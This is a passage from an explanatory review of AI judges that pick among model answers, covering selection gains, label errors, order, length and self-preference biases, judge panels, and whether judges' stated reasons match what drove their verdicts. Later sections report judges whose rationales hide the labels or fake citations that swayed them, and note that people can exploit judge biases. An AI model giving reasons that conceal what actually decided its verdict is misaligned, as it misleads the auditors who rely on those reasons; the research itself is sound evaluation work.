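where p_judge is the average performance of the responses the judge picked, p_greedy that of the greedy responses, and p_oracle that of perfect picks. Suppose greedy responses solve 60 percent of a set of problems, and for 80 percent of the problems at least one of the ten responses is right. A judge whose picks are right 64 percent of the time has h = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. Below zero, the system would do better without the judge.

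Averaged over datasets and generators, the best judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, reached 0.177. The best reward model reached 0.113 and random choice −0.193. Four of the ten judges came out below zero. Recovery starts from random choice instead, and on that scale the best judge captured about 31 percent of the possible gain, the best reward model 26 percent and the greedy response 16 percent. (The conversion is rough, because the published figures are averages of ratios.)

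Judges helped most with instruction following and somewhat with mathematics, but they mostly made programming results worse. In mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the generator made results worse on average. Comparing responses directly usually worked better than rating them from 1 to 5, because many judges were so lenient that several responses tied for the top rating, and some judges rated all ten responses equally high. The result could range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on which of the tied responses the system delivered.

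An operator who relied on RewardBench, a popular test made of pairs of answers, could easily have missed the effect of a judge's size. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic scores only about 4 percent below the 70-billion version, but its helpfulness at selection was 0.039, compared with 0.177 for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs combine answers from different models, so style can give away the better answer more often than it can among ten responses from a single model.

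The judges did worse when they had to guide an answer the generator was still writing. In the beam search that Zhou and colleagues used, the generator writes ten possible next lines, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each of those in two ways. The best judge reached a helpfulness of 0.138. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, reached 0.195 with only 7 billion parameters.

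Six of the judges could also write critiques, which the generator used to revise its response up to nine times. The final responses sometimes beat the greedy responses and sometimes beat the judge's picks from ten separately written ones, but none of the six judges' critiques led to responses that clearly beat both on any dataset. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found critiques that praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and others that raised trivial points of style about correct answers. Some of the resulting revisions turned right answers into wrong ones.

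### Judges of late 2026

The judges in JETTS date from 2024 and are small by current standards. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested much stronger ones. One trial used problems with checkable answers from a collection called PPE. Each problem had sixteen responses, some right and some wrong, and 47.5 percent of all responses were right. The judges scored each response from 1 to 100. Another trial used sets of four candidates from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

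| Judge | Right answer picked from 16 | Right answer picked from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.6% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 74.4% | 82.7% |

If a random pick from sixteen answers is right about 47.5 percent of the time, Opus captured roughly 90 percent of the possible gain over random picking, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning captured about half. In Landesberg's test, which used mathematics problems from the same collection and older judging, the judge captured 30 percent. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but judges have clearly become far better at picking the best answer.

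The results of these trials still depend on the scoring scale. In an earlier run, Subramanian had the same judges score responses from 1 to 6. On average, between 10 and 15 of the 16 responses tied for the top score, and Opus picked a right answer only 67.3 percent of the time. An operator who saw only that run would have thought Opus, one of the best judges available, was mediocre.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by 17 points on the sixteen-response problems, probably because a judge that can reason can solve the problem itself and look for the response that matches. Subramanian's results for decision models support this explanation. Decision models, such as Jev, return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Working alone, the best of the fourteen tested picked a right answer for 79.3 percent of the problems. When GPT-5.6 first wrote an answer to each problem and the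 decision models only checked whether a response agreed with it, all fourteen scored between 87.2 and 92.8 percent. With Jev, this method cost about half a cent per problem, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 as a reasoning judge.

This arrangement is also easier to audit, because anyone can check the answer from GPT-5.6 and the decision model only has to judge whether a response agrees with it. But a mistake in that answer counts against every correct response. The method also needs problems with a definite answer. On the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2, giving the strongest decision model a written answer lowered its accuracy from 87.0 to 81.8 percent.

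Progress is much harder to see when the labels are people's opinions. Subramanian compared judges' scores with human ratings of helpfulness for 300 responses, and every language model judge, from Haiku to Opus with reasoning, had a rank correlation of 0.43 or 0.44. On MT-Bench pairs without ties, GPT-5.6 without reasoning agreed with people 83 percent of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 85 percent in 2023, though the two studies used different samples. Extra reasoning may not help either. In Landesberg's test on 300 Arena prompts, telling the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39 to 35 percent. The baker's question is partly factual and partly a matter of opinion, because a judge can check an oven temperature but has no answer key for how useful an explanation is.

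### Spotting bad choices in advance

An operator could tolerate a fallible judge if they could tell when it was about to choose badly and hand those cases to a person or a stronger model. The obvious signal is the gap between the judge's two highest scores, which in Landesberg's data was nearly always zero and was almost no help in predicting how much a better choice would have gained.

Asking the judge for a 95 percent confidence interval with each score worked better than using the score gap. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74 percent of the time, but wide ones tended to accompany serious mistakes. Landesberg simulated sending a quarter of 500 prompts to the reference, which would pick the best answer for each. Sending the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26 percent of the improvement over random selection that was possible with perfect foresight,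 while selecting by score gap achieved 5 percent.

Subramanian had decision models judge every item first and sent the ones they were least sure about to Opus. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the decision model pplx-decider matched the accuracy of Opus alone while sending it 17 percent of items. On the harder pairs of JudgeBench, it sent 41 percent and scored three points below Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, a confidence threshold chosen on a small sample resulted in Jev sending nothing to Opus. Subramanian concludes that setting the threshold takes a few hundred labelled items from the same task.

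### How far to trust the reference labels

In all these trials, a choice that disagrees with the reference label counts as wrong, even when the label itself is wrong. Experts' labels can be wrong too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from physicists, and gave the problems to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra's answer was right in every case where they found one, and its final score was 49 of 50. A selection trial that used the original answers would have penalised a judge for picking Astra's correct ones.

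Chandra and colleagues considered using a language model to decide whether an agent's formula matched the reference. They decided this would add another source of error, so they reworded the problems to ask for numbers.

Such errors are common in published tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and the model was wrong in only 19. One grader, a program that compares formulas, gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

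These figures are not error rates for whole benchmarks. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and faulty labels are concentrated among those questions. This procedure also cannot find wrong answers that the grader accepted.

Label errors matter more as judges improve. If 5 percent of the labels in a test of paired answers are wrong, and a judge's errors are unrelated to them, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with the labels on 23 percent of pairs. The label is wrong in about one in six of those disagreements. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time disagrees on 9.5 percent of pairs, and the label is wrong in half of them.

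Disagreement among people also limits how often a judge can agree with them. In the MT-Bench study, people agreed with each other on 81 percent of pairs, leaving out ties. If every pair had a truly better answer and people made independent mistakes, each person would be right about 89 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a given person on only about 89 percent of pairs. This limit may partly explain why newer judges do not agree with people more often than GPT-4 did. It is probably not the full explanation, because six of the decision models that Subramanian tested matched human helpfulness ratings slightly better than any language model judge did. Their correlations reached 0.50, although the confidence intervals overlap.

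Noise in the labels also lowers measured recovery. If quality and noise are normally distributed, measured recovery equals true recovery times the square root of the share of within-prompt label variance that reflects real quality. If half of that variance is noise, a perfect judge appears to recover only 71 percent. The labels that Landesberg and Narayan describe probably contain some of this noise, because GPT-5 scored each answer once, at a temperature of 1.

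Measured recovery is too high when the judge and the reference make the same mistakes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges chose among 4 to 40 answers to open-ended questions, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the winners. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty. This is a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the formula for normally distributed scores predicts, with no sign of overoptimisation. But one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is from the same family as the grader. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the measured gain can keep growing without any benefit to users.

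The results of Zhou and colleagues hint at this problem. Their judges helped under every protocol tested on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better response, but under none on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed its instructions. This is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Researchers can avoid fallible labels by writing the candidates themselves, with known differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used such candidates to test how well fifteen judges could identify the best five. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini, ranked partly by length. More comparisons did not help these judges, because their rankings converged on the wrong five. A statistical model that estimated and removed the preference for length found the right five, provided the judge could detect quality.

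## Experiments on consistency: order, length, repetition and self-preference

A consistency test needs no reference labels, so errors in labels cannot distort it. The tester keeps the quality of the answers fixed, changes something that should not matter, and counts how many verdicts change. If a judge prefers A to B when A comes first in the prompt, and B to A when B comes first, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better.

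Passing such tests shows much less about a judge than failing them does. For example, a rule that picks whichever answer comes first alphabetically gives the same verdict in both prompt orders and on every rerun. It also calls identical answers a tie and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but its verdicts have nothing to do with quality.

### Swapping the order

A position flip occurs when swapping two answers changes which one wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. When ties were not allowed, flip rates ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Random verdicts would flip on 50 percent of pairs. A strong preference for one position also causes flips, so DeepSeek-V3.1 was not necessarily guessing, but a single verdict from it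 on these pairs is weak evidence of which summary is better.

The broadest study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0. Among the 16 judges whose flips were counted, the median flip rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7 to 38.0 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

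Norman and colleagues also measured net position bias, how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 percent of pairs when the order is swapped. If it always picks the first answer on those pairs, first answers win 60 percent of all comparisons. If it picks the first answer on half of them and the second on the other half, the net bias is zero, although just as many verdicts depend on order. On MT-Bench, the net bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a net bias of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, which was released almost two years earlier.

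Both the direction and the size of a judge's order bias can differ between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 273 of 329 order-dependent verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model mostly favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 794 of 908 order-dependent verdicts in *BayesJudge*, but its net bias on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. An operator therefore has to measure order bias on the task the judge will do.

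The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends, is to run both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This stops either position from having an advantage, but it doesn't reveal the better answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when the verdicts conflict, exactly one of them is right. On such pairs, a single comparison in random order is therefore right half the time, and so is a tie broken at random. For a choice between two answers, running both orders is on average no more accurate than running one order chosen at random, and it takes twice as many calls.

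Judging each pair a second time with the answers swapped shows which verdicts depend on order, so the operator can send those pairs to a person or a stronger judge. In a round-robin, giving each answer half a point when the two verdicts disagree adds less noise than giving one of them a full point at random. Norman and colleagues report that swapping raised consistency from roughly 60 to 85 percent, a second-hand figure from *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

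Graded verdicts make the second call more useful. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores "much better" as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, with a plus sign if the first answer wins and a minus sign if the second does. Each score is the sum of a preference between the two answers, q, and a preference for the first position, b. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of q but not of b:

score with A first = q + b

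score with B first = −q + b

Half the difference between the scores is q, and half their sum is b. Suppose the judge calls A much better when A comes first (+2) and B slightly better when B comes first (+1). Then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the judge slightly prefers A, although position affects its scores three times as much. The tie rule would have discarded that preference.

Order can still affect results when answers are scored separately, because the items in a rubric also have an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed rubric order with rankings balanced across different orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked candidate changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases.

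### Adding length without quality

Testers can check for length bias by padding an answer with material that adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this to 23 answers containing numbered lists, adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9 percent.

Norman and colleagues offer more recent but less direct evidence. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but note that they tried only one set of instructions. They also did not control for quality. If the longer answers were worse on average, a fair judge would tend to reject them, so a correlation of zero would conceal a bias in favour of length. It would conceal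 the opposite bias if the longer answers were better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* avoided this ambiguity by using answers of known quality, and several of its judges did rank partly by length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length after the judge has given its verdicts. It fits a statistical model that predicts the verdicts partly from the difference in length, then recalculates the win rates as if that difference were zero. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate varied from 23 to 64 percent depending on whether it was asked to be brief or verbose. The correction narrowed that range to 42 to 52 percent and raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. These results are for rankings of whole models. If the same correction were used to choose one answer for the baker, it could penalise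 an answer that is longer because it includes a necessary step.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when comparing two answers than when assessing each alone. This complicates Landesberg's finding that direct comparison resolves most ties, because some judges may resolve them by length or tone. Jeong and colleagues improved accuracy on pairs designed to mislead the judge by having it analyse each answer separately before comparing them. People can also manipulate judges by writing text that exploits their biases.

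### Running the same comparison again

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a judge fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges from different model families compared the answers of two models ten times, with fixed judge versions and a temperature of 0. For both judges, some individual verdicts changed between runs, but the same model won overall in all ten. Both findings held when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. One of the two models was clearly stronger, so the overall winner might be less stable with closely matched models. A stable overall winner also doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict.

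Test-retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it repeats a comparison, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1. Norman and colleagues found that reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the 21 judges, 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias and picked the correct answer on only 64.5 percent of JudgeBench items. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

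Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces random variation but does not remove bias. If a judge picks the better answer in a pair on 70 percent of runs, the majority of five independent runs is right 84 percent of the time. If the judge instead favors the worse answer at the same rate, taking the majority raises the error rate from 70 to 84 percent.

### Comparing an answer with itself

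In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical copies of an answer, so the only correct verdict was a tie. They call a preference for either copy "dark current". They took 102 items from RewardBench 2 and paired each preferred answer with a copy of itself and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. They tested the judges with neutral instructions and with stricter ones that discouraged naming a winner without enough evidence.

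| Judge | Instructions | Identical pairs given a winner | Better answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 0 of 102 | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 0 of 102 | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% |
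| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% |

A judge that always declared a tie would pass the identical-pair test but could not pick the better answer. With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on identical pairs but declared 67 ties when one answer was better, compared with one under neutral instructions. The only judge that failed on identical pairs, gpt-oss-120b, still picked the better answer more often than Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B when all three were given the same instructions.

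With zero failures in 102 pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a larger trial, another Qwen model tied all 485 identical pairs under both sets of instructions. But on the items that tested precise instruction following, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons under the strict instructions. In *The Format is the Filter*, DeepSeek tied only 95.8 percent of comparisons between an answer and itself.

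Identical texts may be too easy to recognise. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers ties. They then gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, showing each pair in both orders. It picked the same position both times on 58 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B also called every identical pair a tie, but on the 60 differently worded pairs it picked the same position both times on 32 and the same answer both times on 27.

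A judge that picks the same answer twice is not necessarily wrong, because two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in other ways. Usami and colleagues avoided this doubt by using pairs of short, differently written programs. They checked by computer that both programs in a pair gave the same output for every permitted input. Three newer judges called all 96 equivalent pairs ties in both orders. In the reported results for Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, they also picked a correct program over a faulty one at least 95 percent of the time. A judge can therefore ignore differences in wording and still detect real ones, at least on simple programs.

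### Checking for cycles

As in the baker's knockout tournament, a cycle makes the winner depend on the order of comparisons. Suppose there are three candidates, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The candidate left out of the first comparison always wins, so an operator could decide the outcome by setting the schedule, without changing any verdict.

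If the three answers have a true order of quality, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. But a judge can make many errors and still produce few cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is independently wrong with probability e. A cycle occurs if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or if only that verdict is right, with probability e²(1 − e), for a total of e(1 − e). A judge that is wrong on 10 percent of pairs would produce cycles in 9 percent of triples, and one that chose at random would produce them in 25 percent.

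Brocai and Becker's six models produced almost no cycles on school texts and essays. If the models' errors had been independent, so few cycles would mean that they made almost no errors outside the pairs they judged to be ties. More plausibly, their errors followed consistent patterns. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

Order bias alone can create cycles. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Judging each pair in both orders turns all three verdicts into ties.

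### Preferring one's own output

A judge may favour text that the same model wrote. The rate at which it picks that text doesn't by itself show bias, because the text may be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to earlier studies, which it says lack direct experimental manipulation. Suppose a judge picks its own model's answers 65 percent of the time, and people who don't know who wrote the answers pick them 60 percent of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference could then be a difference in quality.

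A fairer test compares the judge's choices with a standard that does not come from the judge. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1's chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. If Fable 5.1 judged the two charts and picked its own, quality could not explain the choice, provided Epoch's assessment was right. Fable 5.1 might still be favoring AI work in general, and ruling that out would require having it compare its own output with equally good output from other models.

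A program can also supply the outside standard. PulseAugur's *Study finds no self-preference bias in LLM text revision* summarises an experiment in which a program confirmed that a text broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. Across 85 comparisons, models rejected valid edits to their own text about as often as neutral judges did. A sample this small could easily miss a modest bias, and accepting a correction is a different task from choosing between finished answers.

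Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that advanced capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference matters more when the candidates come from several models, as they can in Cursor's product, and one of those models is also the judge. When all the candidates come from one model, as the baker's four answers did, any bonus for that model's style goes to all of them. Hiding the models' names is a sensible precaution, since labels can also shift verdicts, but it doesn't change the style of the text.

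### Panels of judges

An operator can reduce the influence of one judge's bias by averaging several judges' scores or taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors usually aren't independent, because judges share training data and biases, such as favoring long answers. Voting may then help little, or even make a shared mistake more likely to win.

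Suppose that, among the candidates for one prompt, the noise in each judge's scores has the same variance as quality. A single judge's scores then have a correlation of 0.71 with quality within that prompt. Averaging ten judges with independent noise would raise this to 0.95. If the noise of any two judges has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges raises it only to 0.80, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.82. Five judges already reach 0.79, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

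In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew panels from ten models to score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. They similarly found that agreement with people improved up to about five to eight judges and then fell slightly. Their system uses human ratings to train a separate predictor for each judge. The predictor estimates from features such as length and readability whether that judge will be reliable on a given text. The system then picks the judges most likely to be reliable and weights their scores by that estimate. These panels agreed with people better than single judges or fixed panels did, but the predictors need human ratings for each kind of task.

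CARE is designed to separate quality from the judges' shared biases without human ratings. It looks for several hidden factors in how the judges' scores vary together, and normally treats the strongest shared factor as quality. Zhao and colleagues report that this reduced error by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. But if a preference for length affected all the judges more strongly than quality did, the method could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when it may not be the strongest one.

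## Experiments on whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones

When the baker complains about answer C, the operator may find a sentence in the log such as "C identifies the short rise and gives clear, specific instructions." A judge that always picked the first answer in the prompt could write much the same sentence about any answer that came first. So the sentence may not give the real reason for the verdict, even though it looks like an audit trail that ties features of the answer to the verdict.

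A judge's stated reason is an audit trail only if it describes what determined the verdict, and nothing in how a language model works guarantees that. The model writes its text in order. When a prompt asks for the verdict first, as many do, the written explanation can't have contributed to the choice. It may still be accurate, but the operator can't tell by reading it.

### A version of faithfulness that researchers can test

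*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations for denied requests, defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects how the decision was made. A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason. If a judge picks answers by length, "B is the longest" is a faithful explanation and "B is the clearest" is not.

Nobody can compare a rationale with the whole computation behind a verdict, so researchers extend the consistency test to rationales. They change only a cue, such as a label naming the author, and check whether the verdict or the rationale changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if neither does. With X for the texts, C for the cue, r for the verdict and e for the rationale, the conditions are

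Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where φ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how often it praises detail. The first condition means that the cue doesn't change how likely each verdict is. The second means that it doesn't change what the rationales are like on average.

A judge that always picks the longer answer and calls it clearer will pass this test, because changing the author label won't change its verdict, but its rationales are unfaithful. A judge that prefers answers with a recent date and gives the date as its reason will fail, even though its rationales are faithful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a judge as faithful if the cue has no effect or if the rationale attributes the change in verdict to the cue.

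Another way to test a rationale is to change the feature it cites and see whether the verdict changes, but a negative result can mislead. Suppose the judge wrote that C lost because its temperature was wrong, and C had a second flaw that was enough to make it lose. Correcting the temperature would not change the verdict, even though the rationale was true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes this problem for requests that fail on several independent grounds.

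### Labels that change verdicts but not reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges on 100 pairs of texts from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of short creative writing. They ended the prompt with a false label for each text, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. In a second run they swapped the labels and kept everything else the same. In other runs they used labels for the source (human, expert, language model or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

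The verdict shift rate measures how much the judge's choices change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Verdict shift | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | stories | date | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | stories | date | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | factual answers | date | 30% | 0% |
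| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | date | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | education | 74% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | ethnicity | −3% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | factual answers | ethnicity | 0% | 25% |

Gender labels had almost no effect, and the judges never mentioned them in their rationales. Across all labels, the acknowledgment rate averaged about 10 percent for factual answers and no more than 2 percent for stories. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment with two judges and fewer labels, also found that verdicts shifted and that the judges never acknowledged the labels.

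### How much silence proves

The 2026 paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report how often the judge picked the first text under one arrangement of labels minus how often it did so under the other. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when that answer carried the newer date and 42 percent when it carried the older one, a net shift of 30 percentage points.

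As with net position bias, flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the net figure shows how much a label sways the judge overall but gives only a minimum for the number of flips. For Claude 3 Haiku, at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories got a different winner when the dates were swapped, and none of the 200 rationales mentioned a date.

The middling rates are much harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 114 of its 200 rationales on factual answers (57 percent). If 32 pairs changed winner, 64 of the rationales belong to those pairs. The date could appear in all 64 or in none of them, because 114 rationales mention it and 86 don't. A rate that covered only the changed pairs would show how often the rationales mention the date when the winner changed.

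A mention doesn't prove that the label influenced the choice, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in almost half of its rationales, but ethnicity hardly affected its choices. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in legal reasoning, where every model names the relevant legal authority in its opening sentence. The study therefore swaps the authority for another in cases where the swap should change the verdict. A model that names the authority without using it will keep its old verdict.

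A rationale can omit the date without being false. The prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and a date is not a reason why a story is better, so a judge that lists the winner's merits has answered the question. The label may also affect how the model processes the text. If the date 1950 makes a story's style seem stale, a complaint about stale style accurately reports a distorted reading. For factual answers, the date has some relevance, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be wrong. Still, an auditor could read all 200 of Claude 3 Haiku's rationales on stories without learning that the dates affected its judgments.

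Marioriyad and colleagues used only one prompt, which told the judges to return nothing except the verdict and the reason. This left no room for reasoning first, and the results don't show what would happen if a judge had room to list everything that affected its choice. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer judges

Newer models still show the effect on verdicts and scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. The same sets averaged about 4.9 when described as the judge's own and about 4.5 when described as another model's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets described as their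 own.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested still newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a measure that separates a cue's effect from ordinary instability. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added a cue. If a fake citation changes 12 percent of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 4 percent, the cue's effect is 8 percentage points. The 2026 language model judges showed less bias than the decision models in the same tests, although the same prompts tended to mislead both. The study measured only verdicts, not what the judges' explanations mentioned.

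In a third study, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) did examine the judges' explanations. They took 200 answers to factual questions and made a second version of each, adding source labels and other citation-like features but no new substance, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the altered version 85.8 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash picked it about half the time. When the altered version won, nearly every rationale used words such as "source" or "citation".

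One plausible explanation is that a citation sounds like a merit, unlike a birth year or an author label. A judge can justify its preference by calling an answer well supported, and these rationales often did. This would also fit with judges acknowledging dates more often on factual questions than on stories, though it doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity so often. The rationales did reveal the cue, but they presented it as a strength, so an auditor would have had to check the citations to discover that they added nothing.

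Researchers who count acknowledgments therefore need finer categories than "mentioned" and "not mentioned". *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) counts an acknowledgment only if the model states that it will act on the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has a separate category for reasoning that accepts "the given answer" without naming who gave it.

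### When the verdict stays and the reasons change

A cue can also alter the rationale alone. Tapwal and colleagues looked for this with a new collection of 1,000 summaries and five small open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main test, one language model had written both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

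- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels that credit summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older summarising software. (For these pairs the second label was false.)
- Flip: the same labels the other way round.
- Placebo: credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-After: the flipped labels first, then the original ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues measured how much a judge's rationale changed when its verdict stayed the same. They converted each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The result is 0 for identical texts and 0.5 for texts with no similarity. They report values between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge and interpret these as substantial rewriting. By their formula, those values correspond to a cosine similarity of −0.50 to −0.62.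 Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have a clearly positive similarity, so the figures probably use a different scale or contain an error.

The drift figures from another of their tests are more believable. When they padded one summary with redundant text, explanations for unchanged verdicts drifted by 0.14 to 0.18, and 30 to 55 percent of explanations echoed the cue, for instance by treating the padding as useful detail. But the drift measure can't distinguish a new reason from a reworded one.

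The verdicts changed a great deal when labels were added, but which summary had which label made little difference. Without labels, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs. With labels, it chose summary 1 every time, even when the labels were swapped. By Marioriyad and colleagues' net measure, the shift is zero for three of the five judges, 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for Gemma-2-9B. The paper describes the order as random, which counts against a preference for the first position as the explanation.

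In Reveal-After, between 76 and 85 percent of verdicts changed once the judge saw the corrected labels. Mistral-7B changed 76 percent of its verdicts, even though it had picked the same summary under both arrangements when it saw them separately. Perhaps being corrected prompts these small models to change their answer, regardless of the correction's content.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

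Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy that reverses the usual order of verdict and reason. They call it Proof-Before-Preference, and it has three steps:

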